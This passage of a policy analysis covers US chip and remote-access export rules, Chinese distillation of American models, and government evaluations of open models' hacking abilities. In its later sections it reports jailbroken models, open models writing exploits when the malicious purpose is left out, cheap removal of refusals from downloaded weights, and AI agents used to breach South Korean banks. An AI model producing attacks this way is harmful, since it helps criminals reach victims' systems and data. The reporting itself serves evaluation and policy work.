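The rule covers data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Computing is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total. If each chip is rated at 20,000 TPP, a data centre can give such companies access to 600 chips without exceeding the limit.

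A cluster with 12 million TPP (total processing performance) is small by the standards of leading developers. At 16-bit precision, it can perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, so it would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in both the American Diffusion Framework and China's draft export list. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power to fine-tune a model, serve some customers or train a smaller model, but not enough to train a model at that threshold in a useful time.

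Spreading the work over several sites is not an easy way around the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system. Training one large model across several buildings would usually require such links. A cloud company might still keep separate sites for unrelated jobs, and the law firm expects companies to question how BIS will calculate the total.

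BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network, because it did not think they posed the same threat. A data centre must report this use and may not use the same computing for anything else.

#### Who needs a licence

The licence requirement applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips knowing that they will go to such a data centre. It applies worldwide, including to second-hand sales between foreign companies, and it also covers changes of use. If a Thai company imports chips for local banks and later decides to rent them to ByteDance above the threshold, it needs a licence, even if someone else arranged the original import. The rule still covers chips that have been installed in a foreign-made server.

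BIS formally controls the movement and use of the chips, although some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. BIS therefore did not have to abandon its opinion that cloud computing is a service outside the regulations. Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows that opinion without entirely overturning it. Controlling the chips puts the rule on firmer legal ground than the June directive to Anthropic, because a chip sent to Malaysia has plainly left the United States.

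Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This could affect companies that follow Manus, the agent developer that moved from China to Singapore, because moving their headquarters would not exempt them from the rule if their ultimate parent were still Chinese.

#### The five countries and the chip factories

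Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. BIS also warned that it might impose import restrictions or other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion.

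The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore restricted, unless they can show otherwise. BIS now gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence for such chips. TechSpot expects Chinese designers to find it harder to have chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as a result.

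#### When each part applies

BIS issued an "interim final" rule, which took effect before the public could comment.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The new licence requirements take effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold need a licence to continue |

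A data centre that misses the February deadline and keeps serving these customers will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year or two, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may face disputes over past business too.

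#### What remains open

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so a rule on shipping chips abroad does not cover them.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would deal with remote access directly. It was awaiting review in the Senate in late November, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly warned that the bill would give the government more control over cloud services and expose the company, its customers and its distributors to large legal risks.

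### Access to American models

Chinese developers short of computing power can use distillation to reduce how much they need. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office accused foreign companies, mainly in China, of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns through proxy accounts. It wrote that there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" that came from such exploitation. Five months later, three American security agencies named six Chinese developers.

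The House Homeland Security Committee, which quoted the White House memo when it opened its investigation in April, accepts that distillation can be legitimate. It objects to fraudulent accounts, proxy networks, and breaches of a developer's access restrictions or terms of service. These objections concern how a company obtained the answers, which may be ordinary solutions to mathematics problems or working code that any customer could have requested.

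#### Why export law fits answers badly

A model's answer explaining how to build a controlled weapon component could count as technology under the export regulations, but an answer explaining a bug in a web page probably would not, even if a Chinese laboratory collected ten million such answers.

The government could argue that a model's answers, when used to train a new model, are information needed to develop it. That might make the answers "technology" under US export rules, but they would not require a licence for that reason alone. BIS no longer lists advanced model weights, so neither the new model nor information for developing it has an obvious place on the control list. A commercial company in China could therefore normally receive either without a licence.

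A more basic problem, according to Just Security, is that American controls on military and dual-use technology assume that one known party sends fixed information to another. But a model writes new answers on demand for users who may be anonymous, and neither the developer nor BIS can classify each answer before the user receives it.

In June the government required a licence for all foreign access to two Anthropic models, which avoided the question of individual answers. Mayer Brown warned that if BIS could regulate remote access under existing law, it could also regulate many dealings with foreigners that export controls had traditionally not covered. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because other companies offered comparable abilities. This objection is only partly convincing for distillation, because a rival that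 lost access to the best model could turn to the next best but would still lose some training material.

#### What developers can do themselves

A developer can refuse a customer without an export rule. It can verify who its customers are, look for accounts that act together, limit how much output each account can collect, and close accounts that break its terms. These measures are quicker than licensing, and the developer can adapt them as distillers change their methods.

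Resellers make customer checks less effective, because the direct customer may be a real business with a valid payment card. Developers should catch more of this evasion if they share information about suspicious accounts, but closing an account does not recover the answers already collected through it.

### Weights before publication

Controls on private weights can keep a Chinese company from obtaining a finished American model, which would be worth far more to it than a collection of the model's answers. But these controls cannot stop the company from publishing its own model. Only the Chinese government can easily do that, because the weights are on Chinese computers until the developer uploads them.

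American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over exports of certain AI systems. A clear law would settle some of the doubts that the June directive raised. It would do little to prevent theft, which bypasses licensing, so the developer's own security matters more for that risk.

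### The costs and the difficulty of enforcement

The November rule has already cost chip sellers and cloud companies a good deal of business. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of the delayed business may return once companies get licences. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told Southeast Asian customers they could not ship servers already on order, and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

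Chip sellers are also stricter than BIS. Before the rule, Nvidia had told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. After the rule, chip sellers told some cloud companies that they could buy no Nvidia chips if they rented any computing to Chinese businesses, The Korea Daily reports. The 12-million threshold is of little use to a cloud company that cannot buy chips if it rents to Chinese businesses below that threshold.

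The rule disadvantages the five countries even when no Chinese customer is involved. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, can still download the weights freely. But to expand the hardware that runs them, it must now either get American permission for advanced chips or rent from an American company. The rule therefore weakens the independence that open weights were supposed to give such countries.

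An essay in Tech Policy Press makes this objection more generally, arguing that allies may start building alternatives if they come to see American policy as protectionist or unpredictable. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. China may add to those costs. Its Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

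Smuggling is a problem for any control on chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. As public evidence, they cite trade data in which China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so the figures differ whenever a server made in Taiwan reaches China through Malaysia. Many of the servers are also ordinary ones that need no licence. The prices are better evidence, since servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server.

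Supporters of controls can reply that this is a reason for the November rule, which puts Malaysia and Indonesia under a licence requirement and makes data centres check their customers. But the rule depends heavily on what sellers know, and smugglers try to deceive them. Nanos and colleagues also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of diverted chips, and extra licences for five other countries would not stop those.

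Distillation is even harder to police because it looks like legitimate use. A company testing its software may send a model millions of similar questions, as a distiller would, and a university may keep the answers for research. A limit strict enough to stop every distiller would also block some of the best customers. Penalising fake accounts and concealed resale would interfere less with honest use than requiring a licence for model outputs, but the government would have to prove who was behind the accounts, often with evidence and witnesses in China.

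## Whether chip controls slow China's open models or encourage them

By October 2026, four years after the first American chip controls, Chinese companies were publishing better models than ever. Supporters of the controls think those models would have been even better and come out sooner if their developers could have bought all the chips they wanted. Critics think the controls backfired by pushing Chinese companies towards efficient designs and open release.

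In support of the controls, a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing argued that developing leading AI takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which China is poor at making for itself. On the other side, a commentary in Fortune (2026) credits regulatory pressure with producing a generation of cheap, efficient Chinese models that rival closed ones. *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025) reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, took a similar view in June 2025. But Huawei sells the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, so Ren has a reason to sound confident.

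Both claims can be true, because one is about speed and the other is about how companies design and release their models. A company short of chips can take longer to build each model, make it cheaper to run and still publish it. It is harder to tell whether the controls caused any of this. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, calls it an open question whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity.

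### What happened on GitHub around American policy changes

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined whether chip controls slow China's open models or encourage them. They combined Chinese policy documents, a database of open model releases, activity records from the code-sharing site GitHub, research preprints matched to their authors' countries, evidence of which preprints had company authors, and the text of US patents.

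Their main evidence is an event study, which compares activity just before and after particular dates. They chose four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, the chip controls of 7 October 2022, the expansion of those controls on 17 October 2023, and a revision on 2 December 2024. They counted "forks" of code repositories in the weeks around each event, using the week before it as the baseline. A developer forks a repository by copying it into their own account, usually to change it or build on it.

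After the events, the average repository related to language models gained 0.143 more forks (copies) a week from developers linked to China and 0.012 more from developers linked to the United States, a difference of 0.131. Jin and colleagues also made the same comparison for repositories unrelated to language models and subtracted the result, to remove changes that affected all programming in either country. They found the widest gap around the events that directly limited access to chips, which fits their explanation.

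The study has a serious weakness in how Jin and colleagues distinguished Chinese developers from American ones. They used the time of each fork rather than the developer's location, assigning forks made up to and including hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's timestamps are, a New Yorker who copied a repository at ten in the morning is counted as Chinese, as is nearly everyone who did so during working hours in Europe or India.

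The Chinese part of the day is also three times as long as the American part, so an equal rise around the clock would have made the Chinese figure three times as large. It was about twelve times as large, so the longer window cannot explain the whole result, but a surge of interest in Europe or India could.

The baseline is doubtful for at least one event. The week before 7 October 2022 was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity was likely to rise somewhat afterwards anyway. Subtracting the activity in other repositories would correct for this if the holiday affected both kinds of repository equally, but the 0.131 figure does not include that correction. New models also came out near the events. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, within weeks of the fourth event, and a popular release would have attracted copies regardless of US policy.

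The critics' claim is about companies' decisions to release open models. Even a real rise in forks would not show why companies made those decisions, because forks measure interest in using the models. A Chinese developer who copied code for Meta's Llama raised the count as much as one who copied code for Qwen.

### Research on efficiency

Jin and colleagues also looked for a shift in Chinese research. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six topics: smaller models, more efficient fine-tuning, faster answers, more efficient training, lower memory use, and running models on phones and other small devices. For each topic, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count and measured how that gap changed since the third quarter of 2022, just before the first chip controls. The gap grew in China's favour, which they interpret as a greater Chinese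 emphasis on efficiency.

But the study compared the number of efficiency papers from each country, not their share of that country's AI research. Suppose China went from 100 efficiency papers a quarter to 300 while the United States went from 100 to 150. The measure would rise by 150 even if that share had stayed the same in both countries. The study's charts show that Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so some of the increase probably reflects that growth.

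The study also found that Chinese and American researchers mention Chinese models in preprints at broadly similar rates, but that US patents hardly mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from naming Chinese models, and that patents therefore understate the models' commercial use. Another possible reason for the scarcity of mentions is that the patent office usually publishes an application about 18 months after filing.

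Jin and colleagues found that interest in open models rose around the time of American restrictions. They describe their results as associations, and the evidence supports no stronger claim because it doesn't show what Chinese companies would have done without the restrictions.

### Why Chinese companies publish

Moonshot and Baidu were still keeping their models closed two years after the first chip controls, and began releasing them openly only after DeepSeek released R1. This timing suggests that the controls did not by themselves lead Chinese companies to release open models. Companies that trail their competitors also have reason to release models openly without export controls, as France's Mistral has done. The controls may still have contributed indirectly, by helping to keep Chinese companies behind.

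Leaked minutes of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors give one developer's reasons. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an investor in the company told a Chinese newspaper they were genuine. The business site Huxiu published a transcript, *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), and warned that software had transcribed the recording and might have got names and numbers wrong.

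Liang told the investors that open release was DeepSeek's own choice and part of its vision. In Huxiu's transcript, he contrasts this with the openness of Z.ai, which he says seemed forced. But Z.ai is a competitor, and Liang did not say that a lack of chips had forced it to release its models openly.

Liang also gave a business reason for open models. DeepSeek prices its API to recover its hardware costs in about ten months. Other companies can host the same model, but Liang said their higher costs would keep them from making money at that price. Publishing the weights therefore costs DeepSeek little revenue. That would be true with or without chip controls, as long as DeepSeek remained the cheapest host.

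Liang did connect efficiency directly to the shortage. When computing power is limited, a company that uses it more efficiently can build a larger model. In a translation by the newsletter The Low Down, Liang says American companies have not developed the same ability to cut costs "because they don't have to do it". Luong also thinks that limited computing has led Chinese developers to try alternatives to making models bigger. So there is better evidence that chip controls encouraged efficient design than that they caused open release.

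### How short of computing power China is

According to some accounts of the meeting, Liang estimated that China has 5% of American computing power. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, applies the figure only to DeepSeek, reporting that the start-up believes it has achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of the computing power of leading American companies.

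Estimates for China vary widely. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports one from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Luong cites two estimates of Chinese spending, from Bloomberg Intelligence and Bank of America, and compares the computing used to train particular models.

| What is compared | China | United States | Chinese figure as a share of the American |
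|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and leading American companies, May 2026 (Liang) | Not given | Not given | About 5% |
| Share of world computing capacity, September 2026 (Wu) | 21% | 46% | 46% |
| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2025 (Bloomberg Intelligence) | Under $40 billion | At least $350 billion | Under 12% |
| The same, with a higher estimate for China (Bank of America) | $98 billion | At least $350 billion | At most 28% |
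| Computing used to train a leading model, 2025 (Luong) | 1.5 × 10^25 operations (Qwen3-Max) | 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4) | 3% |

Wu's figure probably includes ordinary computing as well as AI chips, which would make China look stronger. It also conflicts with Hedlin's figure of about 75% for the American share. Bloomberg's figure may make China look weaker, because ByteDance is not among the Chinese companies Luong lists under it. All the estimates put China well behind, and the gap is largest for individual models and developers.

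One reason is that China divides its chips among many developers. Liang told the investors that the United States has perhaps three companies building leading models, while China has far too many, which leaves each with too few resources. According to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026), China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing at the end of September, up 146% in a year. If that figure assumes 16-bit precision, it equals roughly 2.6 million Nvidia H100 chips (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips of that generation in May, less than 1% of the September total. Xinhua, a state news agency, was quoting an official institute, which has reason to emphasise growth.

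Lack of money is another reason, and lifting the controls would not remove it. Liang said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that DeepSeek could not afford it even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) it was raising. Luong adds that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, which leaves developers with less revenue to invest.

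Liang's statements call for some caution because they were part of a pitch to investors. A founder raising money has reason to blame a lag on something money can buy, and Liang told the investors that computing power explained every difference between DeepSeek and its American rivals. But when one of them asked about training after the initial stage, Liang said the bottleneck was high-quality labelled data, which took time and did not depend on money or chips. Liang also said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, which is less flattering than Epoch AI's estimate of an average seven-month gap between the two countries' best models.

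Liang probably didn't expect these remarks to become public. DeepSeek paused its next funding round days after they spread online, according to Fan and Li (2026). One of the remarks suggests that some restricted chips get through the controls. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and so needed Huawei's chips less than its larger competitors did.

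### The delays reported in November 2026

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, describes difficulties at two Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

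GLM-5.5 was already late when the remote-access rule took effect, a week before the report, so the rule does not explain both problems. A source told Reuters that American companies' improved safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. The source expected the rule to delay the release further, from the end of the year to early 2027 or later. The missed November date is therefore evidence that Z.ai depended on the answers of American models, but only weak evidence about chips.

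The Moonshot figure is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, but the rule still allows smaller rentals. Even so, Moonshot has reason to worry. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If the interval did double, the next flagship, Kimi K4, would not come out until about mid-2027.

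These claims come from unnamed people familiar with the companies. If they work for Z.ai or Moonshot, they have reason to blame Washington for a late model, and perhaps to persuade it that the rule does too much harm. American officials and developers of closed models would like to hear that the restrictions work. The missed date is the easiest claim to check, because GLM-5.5 had not appeared by the time of the report.

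Both companies were already adapting. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, about a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, though the company clearly benefits from that claim. After OpenAI and Anthropic blocked Moonshot, it reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

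### What chip controls cannot do

Chip controls cannot take back a model that has already been published. GLM-5.4 shows that a developer can also keep improving an older model while a larger one is delayed, though this still requires some chips.

The controls also cannot stop developers from finding ways to use fewer chips. Many commentators took DeepSeek's success in early 2025 as proof that developers no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips. The technology analyst Gregory Allen rejected that claim in testimony to Congress that year, though he saw some merit in the argument that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls had failed. DeepSeek had reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time for V3, which costs about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Those figures covered only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

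DeepSeek also trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for China to comply with the 2022 controls. The two models therefore show what a Chinese company could do with slightly weakened American chips, but not that it could manage without them.

Efficiency helps a company catch up only while its rivals lack the same methods, so open release gives up some of the advantage. If DeepSeek has a twentieth of a competitor's computing power and learns to get twice as much from each chip, it has the equivalent of a tenth. Once it publishes the method, the competitor can double its own output too, and DeepSeek is back to a twentieth. As an example of how such methods spread, Luong cites large "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each word. DeepSeek helped popularise the design, which is now standard among leading developers.

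This matters less to people who worry about what a model can do in absolute terms. If an ability that needed 10,000 chips last year needs 5,000 this year, a developer with 5,000 can now reach it, whatever its American rivals have. Chip controls can slow a determined developer's progress toward a given level of danger, but they probably cannot prevent the developer from reaching it.

The controls also do little to limit the use of existing models. Luong argues that open models reduce the computing power that factories and logistics companies need for AI. Chinese industry can then collect data from its own operations and use it to build better specialised systems without the most advanced chips.

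### What the next year could show

The remote-access rule offers a better test than the events Jin and colleagues studied, because it should affect some Chinese developers much more than others. Liang said DeepSeek had built all its own computing clusters, while Moonshot reportedly relied on chips abroad. If Moonshot's releases slow over the year to November 2027 and DeepSeek's do not, the rule is a likely cause. Better safeguards against distillation would be a less likely cause, since American agencies have accused both companies of distilling American models.

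Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, with K2.5 in between, so K4 would normally be due around January 2027. An on-time release would not show that the rule had failed, because Moonshot could have done most of the training on chips it rented earlier. The release after K4 will be more informative. Release dates can also mislead, because a company may give a minor update a new name to appear on schedule.

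Averaging the capability lag over the whole year would help with that problem, but the lag could also grow because American closed developers speed up. Researchers could check for this by measuring the lag of American open models such as Amazon's Ergo, because their developers can buy all the chips they can afford. If Chinese open models fall further behind the closed leaders and American open models do not, a chip shortage becomes a more convincing explanation, though better defences against distillation could produce the same pattern.

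None of these measurements would show why companies publish their models. Observing what Chinese developers do as domestic chips become easier to get would help answer that. If they start keeping their best models closed, chip scarcity was probably an important reason for openness. If they keep publishing, the commercial reasons Liang described are probably enough.

A year without a slowdown would also be hard to interpret unless outsiders knew how strictly BIS had enforced the rule. Chinese developers might have found enough Chinese-made chips, or they might have kept using American ones through licences, smuggling or data centres that ignored the rule. BIS could help by publishing how much computing power it licenses for Chinese customers.

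## How much open models add to cyber and biological misuse

Slowing China's open models by a few months is justified only if those models would let attackers do harm they could not do otherwise. They probably would in hacking. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Attackers already use Chinese models, though often together with American closed ones. The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner.

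### What to compare an open model with

A criminal who wants to break into a bank already has free scanning tools, last year's open models and subscriptions to closed ones. Researchers often use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a new open model makes possible beyond what those tools already allow. The new model adds little if a closed model would have written the same malicious program on request, and more if the closed model would have refused or its developer would have noticed and closed the account.

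An open model that scores below a closed one can still be the best tool available to an attacker for work that the closed one refuses. Test scores therefore do not directly measure how much open models add to misuse. In the 2026 comparisons described below, American government testers switched off the filters that closed developers run around their models, to measure the most each model could do. An attacker has to deal with the public version, filters included.

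### The lag on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gave the institute's first estimate of how far open models trail the frontier in these abilities. The estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

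The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and finding flaws in programs. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight typically required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

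The upper figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and tries to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack.

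Other estimates are close. A study summarised in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind. Its researchers asked security professionals to estimate how long each task would take a person, then worked out how long a task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months.

Measuring the lag in months leaves out price, and the open models are cheaper. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker going after one well-defended target would still want the stronger model, but someone trying thousands of badly defended targets might do better with the cheaper one.

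### What American testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has tested several Chinese models. In 2025 it found that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every test, with the widest margins in software engineering and cyber tasks. That November, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American models. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier across all subjects, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

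By July the gap in hacking was smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, in agreement with AISI. CAISI used two main tests:

- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model must build the most powerful exploit it can. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, at worst to control the machine. The score is the share of 16 possible milestones that the model reaches across all the flaws.
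- CTF-Archive draws on 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and the score is the share the model solves.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | No score | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% (joint British and American test) | No score |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
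| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The Kimi score comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before Moonshot released the weights. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in that test, about eight points below Kimi and slightly higher than in CAISI's own report.

The joint test also counted how often each model achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access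 and told it to.

Four publicly available closed models had already completed The Last Ones, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten. Kimi K3 added nothing for an attacker who could get past those models' filters, but it was a clear step up from GLM-5.2 for anyone who could not. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar improvement. Kimi K3 succeeded in a set of simulated attacks where GLM-5.2 had solved no challenges, but it had no verified success on Irregular's hardest set.

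### The September finding about GLM

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. If Z.ai used the public version of Fable 5, its safeguards may have lowered its scores.

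The House chairmen cite a September finding that Z.ai's newest open model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. They add that NIST called the Z.ai model the most cyber-capable open model released so far. But they don't name the American developer or its tests, and they give no scores.

Anthropic first assessed Mythos Preview by having it search for unknown flaws and build exploits for them, because no public exploit test was hard enough. Matching the model on ExploitBench would be a lesser achievement than matching it on that task, because ExploitBench supplies the flaw.

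The timing fits AISI's estimate. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so a lag of four to seven months would put an equally capable open model between August and November. But AISI had warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber tests. On that trend, models would not have reached its level until around November, so a Chinese open model that reached it by September was ahead of the trend.

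It would also be a large improvement for Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in July. Special training could explain some of the improvement. The September finding is good reason to think that open models can now build exploits they could not build in the summer. The claim that GLM matched Mythos Preview is less certain, because it comes second-hand from a developer that competes with Z.ai.

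### Safeguards on a downloaded model

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI gave it, even when testers used a published "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which stated no malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either. An attacker could therefore often use these models without removing their safeguards, by leaving the malicious purpose out of the request.

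Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals. The House chairmen put the cost of doing this to Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A criminal group could afford that, and most attackers wouldn't have to pay it, because one person can upload the altered model for everyone else.

Newer protective training has helped models resist hostile prompts, but users can still bypass the safeguards. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks than other Chinese open models it had tested, but noted that people who run a model themselves can get around even robust safeguards. AISI also considers refusal training often easy to reverse. It thinks combining several protective methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

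A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that people who remove the model's refusals get less dangerous information from it. This is more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model can be useful to most customers without detailed information about dangerous viruses, but a good programming model needs information about how software fails.

Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards, and would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. One analyst told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai can check users on its own servers but not people who download the model, so the restriction would work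 only if the published version lacked those functions. The September finding suggests that the published version kept much of the ability.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean financial companies. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000, and KB Kookmin and Hana far fewer each. The total was at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026).

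The American security company CrowdStrike linked the attacks to one internet address, where the attacker had left files open to view. According to Coker (2026) in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that directs an AI model to test a network for weaknesses. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran some of its sessions on GLM-5.3 and on xAI's closed model Grok 4.6.

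CrowdStrike also found a request for help with a CV, which gave an age of 26 and a location in Guangdong province. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the user had first entered a birth date that would have made them 19. South Korean police were still considering whether an individual or a group was responsible. They had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of which were used to hide the attacker's tracks.

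| Claim | Who made it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaked from seven financial companies | South Korean authorities and companies | Confirmed by 9 October, according to Jhoo (2026), in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* |
| The attacker ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model | CrowdStrike | Supported by files on the attacker's servers |
| The attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money | CrowdStrike | Moderate confidence |
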